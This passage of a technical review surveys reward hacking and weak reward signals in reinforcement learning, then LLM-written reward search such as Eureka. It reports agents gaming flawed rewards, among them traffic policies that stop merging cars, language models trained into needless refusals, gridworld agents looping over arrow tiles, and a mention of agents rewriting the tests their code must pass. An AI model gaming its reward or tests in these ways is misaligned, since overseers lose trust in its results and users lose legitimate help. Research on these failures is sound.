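| Road traffic | Continuous acceleration of each controlled car | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Continuous dose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, cars from a side road had to merge onto a highway. The true reward favored short commutes, but the written reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars while slowing the others slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging cars instead, which can earn more of the written reward. In a hypothetical case with ten cars, if nine drive at 30 meters per second while the tenth stands still, the average speed is 27. If the tenth car merges and slows everyone to 25, the average is 25. The passengers in the stopped cars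 never arrive, but there are too few of these cars to lower the average much.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition. Phase transitions make testing on small models risky, because the true reward can hold up through several increases in model size and then collapse. A good correlation between the written and true rewards doesn't rule this out. In most of the cases they examined, the two rewards were positively correlated, even in rollouts of policies that exploited the difference between them. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported did little better than guessing on at least one task.

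Some of the "true" rewards were less convincing than others. In the insulin task, larger networks did better at reducing the patient's health risk, which the written reward measured. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because the true reward was the cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. The two goals do conflict, but many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment.

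In the traffic environment, Pan and colleagues varied the number of possible actions by rounding the network's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, steps of 0.5 leave 5 choices and steps of 0.1 leave 21. With the network size fixed, finer steps left the written reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

The agents with finer control didn't earn more of the written reward. They found policies that scored about as well but served the intended objective worse. This is evidence that more actions can make a flawed reward more harmful, but it is limited to one environment and one network size. The extra actions were also intermediate values on a single scale, which is very different from thousands of separate products or robots.

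### Larger models in 2026

Later work doesn't show that larger models always hack more. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A separate, larger model judged which answers were hacking, such as needless refusals. The table gives the share of hacking answers on clear-cut questions.

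| What the reward checks | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Refusal, plus words shared with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Both of these, plus words for things in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The simplest reward was deliberately lopsided. On a risky question, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a harmless one, answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5. If a model believes that a question is risky with probability p, refusing has the higher expected reward when

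$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p)$$

which is true whenever p is above one third. In the training data, 234 of 649 questions were risky, or 36%. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would therefore earn more by refusing everything.

This may explain why size helped here but hurt in Pan's traffic task. Even the smallest language model can refuse, so finding the exploit doesn't require extra capacity. Extra capacity does help a model recognize harmless questions, which earn more reward when answered. In the traffic task, only the larger networks learned the exploit of stopping the merging cars. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they also measured hacking differently from Pan.

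Using a larger model didn't fix the reward's flaws, though. After training on the simplest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse answers than before in 54.9% of comparisons. That reward deducted 0.01 points per word and didn't depend on an answer's content. A six-word answer to a harmless question earned 1.54 points, including a small bonus for exceeding five words, while a careful 100-word answer earned 0.60.

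Adding checks to the reward didn't always reduce hacking. Giving credit for words that named things in the image raised the hacking rate at every size, because a model could mention objects without using them to answer. When a strong model judged whether answers to questions about charts relied on the image, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks differed as well as the checks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the better judge.

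The training algorithm also affected how often models exploited the reward, although Google DeepMind (2020) attributes this kind of exploitation to a badly specified task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Yao and colleagues tested several algorithms on a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and much less for anything else. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO, depending on model size, and 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others.

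All these models chose each token from a full vocabulary and wrote up to 256 tokens. If the vocabulary is rounded to 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1280 possible answers of the full length. Yao and colleagues didn't vary the number of possible answers, so their results can't show whether a smaller action set would have reduced hacking.

### Hacking with only a few moves

*AI Safety Gridworlds* is a 2017 set of small test environments that track a hidden safety score as well as the reward the agent sees. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted it for language models, which read each grid as text and reply with a simple move. In the Boat Race environment, the agent is meant to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction.

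Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward settled near 22 while the hidden score ended near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. It got a hidden score of 48 but earned only 24 in visible reward, barely more than the agents that went back and forth.

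Before training, the smaller models did badly on both measures and had no such gap, so Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the training produced it. They then tried several remedies. Comparing individual steps as well as whole attempts didn't help in the two environments where they tried it. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for more random choices had no effect on the exploits, and a large one made the models' output incoherent. The models found a rewarding habit so early that they never sampled the safer policy, so a better learning rule would have had no examples of it to reinforce.

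### Do more actions create more exploits?

A large action set is therefore not necessary for reward hacking. In Pan's experiments, too, a reward led to hacking in an environment with 3 actions, while neither reward tested in a game with 18 actions led to hacking as networks grew. These environments differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that extra actions are harmless. Pan's rounding test is more direct evidence because it changed the number of actions while keeping the environment and network size the same.

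The rest of the case that larger action sets lead to more hacking is inferred. If a pair of rewards is hackable, it stays hackable when the agent gets more policies, because the two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order are still available. The cleaning robot example shows that an extra option can also make an unhackable pair hackable. But we can conclude little from this about neural networks, because their adjustable probabilities make almost any imperfect reward hackable even with two actions. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with more actions can move from gaming an evaluation to tampering with it, for example by rewriting the tests that their code must pass. The example is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure how often adding actions increases hacking.

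The kind of action probably matters more than the number. Buying another 1,000 robots would double the warehouse's possible assignments to 2 million without creating a new type of exploit, but adding a single cancel command would let the agent use the earlier trick of canceling and repeating an assignment for more reward.

A large action set can make some exploits harder to find. If only one assignment out of a million triggered a counting error in the reward, a scheduler making 10,000 random assignments per shift would have about a 1% chance of finding it in a given shift. The cancel-and-repeat trick works with any assignment, so the scheduler could find it almost immediately. A designer who notices that a command allows such a trick can mask the command whenever it serves no purpose, which closes the loophole without adding another term to the reward.

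## Recognising a reward that gives too little signal

An agent can learn almost nothing from a reward that matches the intended objective exactly. The weights barely change whenever all attempts earn about the same reward, which is more likely with a large action set. The scheduler rewarded only for a perfect shift was an extreme case.

### How rare success and many actions flatten the gradient

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single decision and a policy with one independent parameter θ(a) per action. The softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities by making each π(a) proportional to e^θ(a). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the gradient of the expected reward J as

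$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

where r(a) is the action's reward and r̄ is the average reward under the policy. Suppose an untrained policy chooses uniformly among N actions, and a fraction p of them earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Then r̄ is p and every probability is 1/N. Each of the pN good actions has a gradient component of (1−p)/N, and each of the (1−p)N bad ones has −p/N. Adding up the squares gives the squared length of the gradient:

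$$\|\nabla J\|^2 = pN\Big(\frac{1-p}{N}\Big)^2+(1-p)N\Big(\frac{p}{N}\Big)^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The numerator is the variance of the reward, which is small when success is rare. The denominator is the number of actions, so a larger action set makes the gradient smaller even if the success rate stays the same.

| Actions | Good actions | Success rate | Gradient length | Updates to reach 50% success |
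|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.095 | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | about 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001 | about 2.5 million |

The last column assumes exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, which Mei and colleagues use in their proofs. The two larger action sets have the same success rate, but the million assignments include 100 good ones with separate parameters, and a success with one of them gives the policy no information about the other 99. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) has a similar result for sampled actions, showing that on some problems training plateaus for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability.

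Training does eventually approach the best possible expected reward. Mei and colleagues prove that, with N actions and a uniform start, the shortfall after t exact updates is at most 5N²/t. For a million actions, this bound guarantees nothing until about 5 trillion updates. A real scheduler also has to sample its actions, and at a success rate of 0.01%, a batch of 100 decisions has about a 1% chance of containing a success.

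Neural networks reduce this slowdown because they share parameters between actions. Suppose the 100 good assignments all send a nearby robot with a full battery, and a single parameter controls the probability of all such assignments. The gradient for that parameter is p(1−p), or about 0.0001, which does not depend on N. The policy then reaches 50% success in about 25,000 updates instead of 2.5 million. Learning is still slow when success is rare, even though the number of actions no longer slows it further. Sharing also depends on good features, since a policy must give equal probability to two assignments with identical features. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence to the best action for policies with shared features, but only under conditions on how the features of different actions relate.

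Policy gradient can stall even when exploration is not the problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, trained classifiers with only 6 or 10 possible answers, few enough to compute the exact gradient, so the agent could not miss good answers through unlucky sampling. The networks had first learned to put nearly all their probability on answers that were now wrong. Policy gradient failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the right answers succeeded quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time policy gradient needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while the time for supervised training grows no faster than ln(1/σ). At σ = 0.01, 1/σ² is 10,000 and ln(1/σ) is about 4.6.

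### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

Under GRPO, if all G attempts at a task earn the same reward, each one equals the group's average, every advantage is 0, and the group teaches nothing. With a pass/fail reward and independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The table gives the result for groups of eight.

| Success rate | Chance that all eight score the same | Useful groups per 100 |
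|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 1 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 8 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 99 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 8 |

In an idealized model of GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that progress on a task per update is proportional to [p(1−p)]^(3/2), where p is the success rate. Learning is therefore about 127 times as fast at a success rate of 50% as at 1%. It is as slow at 99% as at 1%, but at 99% the policy has little left to learn.

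### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model that scores answers on a continuous scale seldom gives two attempts exactly the same reward, but it can give them nearly the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this slows training. The time a language model needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

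$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here x is a training prompt, y is an answer from the initial policy π₀, and r is the reward model's score. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. This minimum also applies to progress on the intended objective while the model trains on r. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It shows that low variance guarantees slow progress, but not that high variance makes progress fast.

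Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy writes poor, fair and good answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish. An accurate reward model gives gibberish 0 and the other three 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. A less accurate one gives gibberish 0 and the others 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0, which ranks the poor answer above the fair one. By Mei's formula, the second model pushes the policy toward the good answer 57 times as hard. The first model's scores cover nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1, but the three answers that the policy usually writes are at most 0.02 apart.

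Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. They used the scores of a strong public reward model as the true reward, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.11. The other five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one imperfect model worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

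After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative sign means little, because these figures come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be extreme. Accuracy did matter in longer training, where the true reward leveled off sooner under an imperfect reward model and could start to fall. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but no matching gain in the true reward because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write.

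### The echo trap

Rewards can start out varied and become more alike during training. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter language model on a slot-machine task and two grid games, Sokoban and Frozen Lake, with up to 10 moves per attempt. Performance often improved and then collapsed. In the slot-machine task, the model at first reasoned about its options in varied ways but later repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training reinforces a phrase that happened to earn reward, so the attempts become more alike and fewer differences in reward remain to correct the habit.

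In Frozen Lake under PPO, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was near its best, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In the slot-machine task, the spread was lowest around step 70 and the reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10, so the spread could not be used as an early warning.

A policy can get worse when its reward gives too little signal, although a vanishing reward gradient alone should only stop it from changing. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, attribute the damage to two other terms that many training objectives include. These are a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting point, and an entropy bonus, which encourages random choices. They sorted tasks by the spread of their rewards and found that the reward's part of the gradient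 shrank with the spread, while the part from these two terms stayed the same. On tasks with little spread, the policy therefore mostly learned to satisfy terms unrelated to the task.

### Partial credit and its limits

The most direct remedy is to replace the pass/fail reward with a graded one. If the warehouse scheduler's reward is the share of orders that leave on time, instead of a single point for a perfect shift, eight imperfect shifts will usually earn eight different rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and successful training runs, recommends this despite the added risk of reward hacking.

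A graded reward must also vary among the attempts that the policy makes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. It never succeeded, so they tried methods meant for sparse rewards. One estimates the value of each reasoning step by starting new attempts from before and after it. Those attempts all failed too, so every step had a value of 0. Another uses a helper model to judge the steps. Helpers that could solve 65% or 85% of the graphs gave about half the steps a non-zero advantage, but the trained model still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Encouraging diverse answers didn't work either.

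### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

The same model did learn to solve the large graphs from the plain pass/fail reward when half of its training tasks were easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each. Some other easy graphs did not help. Graphs with two long branches taught the model to check two branches and then guess, and graphs with five very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching. Prakash and Buvanesh used only one model and one kind of puzzle, but it is plausible that easier tasks in other settings also need to exercise the skill that the hard task requires.

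Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of such mixtures in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. For a simplified language model and tasks that require a chain of steps, they prove that the initial gradient becomes exponentially small beyond a certain chain length. If the training set contains chains of gradually increasing length, learning one length makes the next learnable, and progress is steady. If the gaps between lengths are large, training goes through long plateaus and sudden jumps. They saw the same pattern when language models learned to multiply numbers with varying digit counts.

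When no suitable easy tasks exist, a program can sometimes build them. In *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares successful and failed attempts to find missing skills, such as looking up the right customer record, and then writes a practice environment that rewards each one. On a customer-service test, the trained agent passed 48.2% of tasks, 15.3 points more than before. It beat GRPO on the original tasks by 10.4 points with less than a quarter of the attempts. TRACE also trains a separate add-on for each skill and combines them, so the denser rewards may not explain the whole gain.

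Another option is to discard tasks that give no learning signal. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), a GRPO variant called DAPO drops groups with identical rewards and draws new tasks to replace them, but only after generating the attempts. If every task had a success rate of 1%, DAPO would need about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts, for each useful group. GRESO avoids generating some of the uniform groups by predicting them from earlier rewards. *LEEPS* (2026) also chooses tasks before generating any attempts, and deliberately includes some whose usefulness is still uncertain. This matters because a task that is impossible now may become learnable later, and a selector that never retries it would keep excluding it.

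Filtering also helped against the echo trap. In the Frozen Lake runs under PPO, keeping the 75% of tasks with the widest reward spread delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less from filtering. In the later experiments of Wang, Gui and colleagues, filtering raised GRPO's best success rate from 12.1% to 21.1% in Sokoban but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.9% in Frozen Lake, where the results of moves are partly random. When they made the game more random, the advantage of filtering disappeared, presumably because luck accounted for much of the reward spread.

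A designer who has some correct answers can also start with supervised training. On a question-answering task, Razin, Zhou and colleagues raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54 this way. With only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the supervised steps, they still reached 96% of the reward they got with the full supervised phase.

### Adding noise to the reward

Another remedy, from *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is to add a small random number to every reward. The noise averages zero and typically has a standard deviation of about 0.03, where a correct answer earns 1 point. On several mathematics datasets, GRPO with noise did about as well after 1,000 steps as ordinary GRPO after 9,000. With Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.8% on grade-school problems and from 48.0% to 52.6% on the harder MATH set. Noise also sped up training for four Llama and Mistral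 models.

The theorem about reward variance doesn't explain the gain, although Wei and colleagues say it does. The theorem concerns differences between the scores of different answers, whereas random noise is unrelated to the answers. The paper also proves that the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, so it can't make a flat objective steeper. The noise does change the individual updates. GRPO normally divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so in a group of eight failures, noise of 0.03 becomes advantages of ordinary size in random directions. The resulting updates may help the policy leave a bad habit, but they contain no information about which failure was closest to success.

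The experiments fit this interpretation. Noise made no difference when the reward was already continuous, and noise about ten times larger could harm performance. Before training, the Qwen model already solved 85% of the grade-school problems and 39% of MATH, so the results are not evidence that noise can help a policy that never succeeds. They also seem to conflict with RAGEN-2, where updates unrelated to the task did harm. Random updates may be more harmful in multi-turn games than in single-answer mathematics, but neither paper tests this.

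### Telling weak signal from other failures

A flat reward curve often has a simpler cause than any of these, such as answers being cut off before they are complete. In Verma's first attempt at an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so none could score. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of answers were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. Verma therefore checks whether attempts finish, and whether the scoring program can find the answer in them, before changing the learning rate.

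If the scoring works, the most useful number is the share of groups with identical rewards, split into all-wrong and all-right. In another of Verma's runs, every group was all-wrong and the reward stayed at 0 for 156 steps. A short test before training would have caught this. If a task's success rate is 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The table lists other signs that distinguish weak signal from the two failures it most resembles.

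| What to check | Too little signal | Learning rate too high | Exploration has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards within a group | Nearly all the same | Varied, at least at first | Nearly all the same |
| Attempts at the same task | Different, but equally rewarded | Different, with quality swinging between updates | Nearly identical |
| Reward over time | Flat from the start, or flat once the learnable tasks run out | Jumps or collapses | Flat after an early rise |
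| Change that should help | Easier tasks or a graded reward | A lower learning rate | More random choices, or an earlier copy of the policy |

When the learning rate is too low, rewards vary within groups and the average rises slowly, and a higher rate speeds it up. A higher rate doesn't fix a weak signal. On the question-answering task where supervised training helped so much, Razin, Zhou and colleagues tried learning rates 10 to 1,000 times the default, and the reward fell from 0.10 to between 0.01 and 0.05. Higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses, which make choices more random, also lowered it.

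A healthy-looking gradient can mislead, because it may come entirely from the KL penalty and entropy bonus. Varied wording doesn't prove that a policy is still exploring, because a model can produce many versions of a template that ignores the task. To detect this, RAGEN-2 measures how often the model's probabilities can match a piece of reasoning to the task that produced it. Across runs, measures of this kind correlated with success at up to 0.39, while entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. Weak signal can also end exploration. According to *Action Guidance* (2020), many updates on zero-reward attempts make the policy in strategy games settle early on a few actions, so its method skips those updates.

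Groups in which every attempt is correct point instead to saturation, where the tasks have become too easy. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that plateaus could usually be traced to tasks that were too easy, tasks that were practically impossible, or faults in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

A run can be worth continuing even when a high share of its groups are wasted. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

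## Having a language model write the reward as code

A language model can do much of the trial and error in designing a reward. It reads a description of the task, writes several reward functions as short programs, and revises the best one after seeing how well an agent learned from it. The language model runs only to write new programs. The simulator then executes each program at every step of training, often millions of times, which uses almost no compute.

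### One round on a button-press task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows a real search in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. Each action is four continuous numbers, three to move the arm's hand and one to set its gripper.

The language model received a description of the task and information about the environment, but not the environment's built-in reward. It wrote eight candidate reward programs, with terms for behaviors such as reaching the button, pressing it and staying centered. A screening step checked the programs for errors, and all eight passed. Some methods also try to discard unpromising rewards during screening, because the next step takes the most compute.

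PPO then trained a separate policy on each reward for 1 million steps, and the search ranked the policies by benchmark score. The best policy completed the task 89% of the time and the worst never did, although the same language model had written both rewards from the same prompt. The search kept the best reward, showed the language model how each term in that reward had changed during training, and asked for revised versions to start the next round.

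Five rounds of eight candidates take 40 trainings, or 40 million steps. Harder tasks take far more. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) allowed 128 trainings per search on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Each training took about an hour on average, so a full search would take more than five days if it trained one policy at a time. Candidates in the same round can train in parallel, but a new round can't start until the previous one has finished.

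### Eureka

The button-press search used Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which most later systems extend. Eureka gives GPT-4 a short task description and the parts of the environment's source code that define the state and action variables. The prompt also contains general advice on writing rewards, but no task-specific examples or templates.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round, which was enough for at least one to run without errors in every environment. Eureka kept the highest-scoring reward and asked for 16 revisions of it in the next round, for five rounds in total. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, which required up to 400 training runs for each task.

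Each program also has to return its reward terms separately, so that Eureka can show GPT-4 how each one changed during training. Suppose a warehouse scheduler gets 60% of orders out on time. That score alone doesn't show what to change. But if the bonus for carrying parcels kept rising while on-time deliveries stayed flat, the robots are probably driving parcels around without delivering them, and the bonus is too large. Without this feedback on individual terms, Eureka's average score on one collection of tasks fell by 28.6%.

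One example in the paper is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first draft was

$$R = e^{-20u} + d$$

where u measures how far the object is from the target orientation and d is the distance from the fingertips to the object. The second term has the wrong sign, since the hand earns more by staying away from the object. A revised version was

$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30u} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,p$$

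Now the hand earns the most reward when it touches the object. The new term p penalizes spinning the object too fast, but it jumps to 1 just above a speed limit of 0.5 and then shrinks as the speed rises, to 0.08 at a speed of 1. Eureka selects rewards by the policies they produce, so an odd term like this can remain if it does no harm during training.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, all with continuous motor commands. They report that it beat rewards written by the benchmarks' expert designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on all 9 tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The designers had tuned the training settings to suit their own rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could pick the best of hundreds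 of trained policies, while the human rewards went through no such search in the experiment.

Writing 16 candidates and then 16 revisions worked better than writing 32 candidates at once. On several two-handed tasks, starting Eureka from the human-written reward gave better results than using that reward alone or running ordinary Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

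### Eureka with other language models

Later comparisons often put results on a common scale:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{\text{human} - \text{sparse}}$$

A score of 0 matches training directly on the benchmark score, which is often sparse, and a score of 1 matches training on the human-written reward. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka on seven robot tasks with 80 candidate rewards per task. Eureka averaged 0.63 with the small language model GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o.

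The second figure, which makes Eureka look twice as good as the human designers, depends heavily on one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human reward scored only 0.11 on that task, and the sparse reward scored 0.04. Normalization divides Eureka's gain over the sparse reward by this gap of 0.07, which turns its raw score of 0.52 into 6.9. Over the other six tasks, Eureka averages about 0.83 with the small model and 1.19 with GPT-4o. The stronger language model still helps, but the advantage over human rewards is modest.

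A single search can also produce a poor reward by chance. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks with another small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The average run did worse than the environment's default reward on all five. Each action in these tasks consisted of between 1 and 24 continuous values.

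### Choosing which reward to revise

Eureka starts each round by putting the previous round's best reward in the prompt, even if an earlier reward was better. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2E* that an unlucky round can therefore set the search back.

REvolve (2025) keeps a population of rewards instead. Its original version used people's feedback on the trained policies. The automatic version that Li and colleagues tested stores up to 13 good rewards and usually picks high-ranking ones as parents. The language model either modifies one parent or combines two, with equal probability. In Gao's test with GPT-4o, REvolve averaged 2.03, or about 1.11 without the cabinet task, which is close to Eureka's result.

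RF-Agent arranges all the rewards in a tree, where each revision is a child of the reward it came from. To decide which branch to extend, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\hat Q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right)$$

The first term is the child's score, scaled from 0 to 1 and updated when its descendants score well. N is the number of times the search has visited a reward, so the square root gives more weight to branches visited less often. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert policy. It guides the search when all the early scores are near zero.

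The weight λ shrinks as the search proceeds. Suppose a parent has had 20 visits, one child scores 0.8 after 12 visits, and another scores 0.5 after 2 visits. If we leave out v, the children's totals are 1.08 and 1.20 when λ is 0.4, so the search explores the less-visited child. When λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.87 and 0.67, so the search returns to the higher-scoring one.

RF-Agent also varies the language model's instructions. The model may be told to change the reward's structure or weights, combine it with other good rewards, revise it based on the whole chain of earlier versions, or write a deliberately different one. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 on the seven tasks, against 0.63 for Eureka and 0.67 for REvolve. Without the cabinet task, its lead over Eureka is 1.25 to 0.83. With GPT-4o, that lead shrinks to 1.34 to 1.19, so a careful search may matter most when the language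 model is weak.

Gao and colleagues also tested ten two-handed tasks with 512 candidates each, and RF-Agent again did better overall than Eureka and REvolve. This advantage did not appear in two later reruns on the same benchmark, which used fewer candidates and other language models. With 128 candidates, the average success rate was 79.2% for Eureka and 70.7% for RF-Agent. With about 80 candidates, it was 66.4% for Eureka and 65.1% for RF-Agent.

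The first of these reruns comes from Li and colleagues, whose system, ARBO, lets a language-model agent run the search. They had found that tree search wastes much of the information it collects, since 77% of 684 candidates across seven tasks neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt. ARBO's agent works in a folder that contains every earlier program, score, training curve and error message, along with its own notes. It chooses what to read and writes the next batch of programs, but it can't run the evaluation or change the records. ARBO instructs it to start afresh on a fixed schedule, during the first five rounds and again after 20 rounds without improvement.

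On the ten two-handed tasks, ARBO reached a success rate of 91.8% and came first on seven. The paper's headline gain of 29.9% is relative to the average of five other methods, and the gain over Eureka, the best of the five, is 16%. After 64 candidates, ARBO had already passed every other method's final result. But it processed about 27 times as many tokens per candidate as Eureka. That may be worthwhile when each training run takes an hour, but the extra tokens would matter more in a fast simulator.

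### Changing how new rewards are written

Other systems keep Eureka's general loop but change how the language model produces candidates. R\* (2025) alternates between revising a reward's structure, sometimes by exchanging parts between two good rewards, and adjusting its weights to agree with comparisons made by several language-model critics. Its developers released no code, so Li and colleagues rebuilt it. Their version had the best score on two of the ten two-handed tasks but never succeeded on another. Its average success rate of 64.0% was the lowest of the six methods.

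R2E gives the language model three roles. The Explorer writes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious repairs to the current best reward, and the Evolver combines good ones. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards found so far. After a first round without roles, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates, but by the fifth round the Guardian and the Evolver write eight each. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9, the Evolver's 17.7 and the Guardian's 18.8. The Explorer is still useful if revising one of its rewards leads to better ones.

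Chang and colleagues also varied the budget. The table shows success on a pen-handling task for two robot hands.

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Trainings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 38.7% |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 65.2% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 60.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 75.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 89.7% |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 95.3% |
| 7 | 16 | 112 | 91.7% |

Five rounds of 8 candidates beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks tested, with fewer trainings. This fits Ma's finding that revision helps more than extra first drafts. Beyond five rounds, though, adding candidates to each round helped more than adding rounds.

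In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model builds a library of separate reward terms, called modules, instead of rewriting whole programs. A good module stays available even if the reward that introduced it did badly. In each round, MLREF makes three versions of the library, trains a policy under a reward from each, and merges the successful versions. If all three score too far below the earlier best, it goes back to the previous library.

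MLREF sets a module's weight partly from the language model's judgment and partly from how closely the module's reward tracked performance during training. This correlation can be misleading. For example, the warehouse's carrying bonus might rise alongside on-time deliveries early in training and so gain weight, until driving in circles earns more reward than delivering. Returning to an earlier library would correct this only after a training run had failed.

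Liu's tests covered 17 robot tasks with about 80 training runs each. MLREF had the best average in both groups of tasks, but the best individual result on only 6 of the 17. On the ten two-handed tasks, it averaged 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for Eureka. On the other seven, it scored 3.29 on the normalized scale, a reported gain of 25% over RF-Agent. The cabinet task again has a large effect, so the last column below gives three papers' averages without it.

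| Test | Method | Average score | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent paper, 7 tasks, GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| R2E paper, 6 tasks, Qwen3-Max | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
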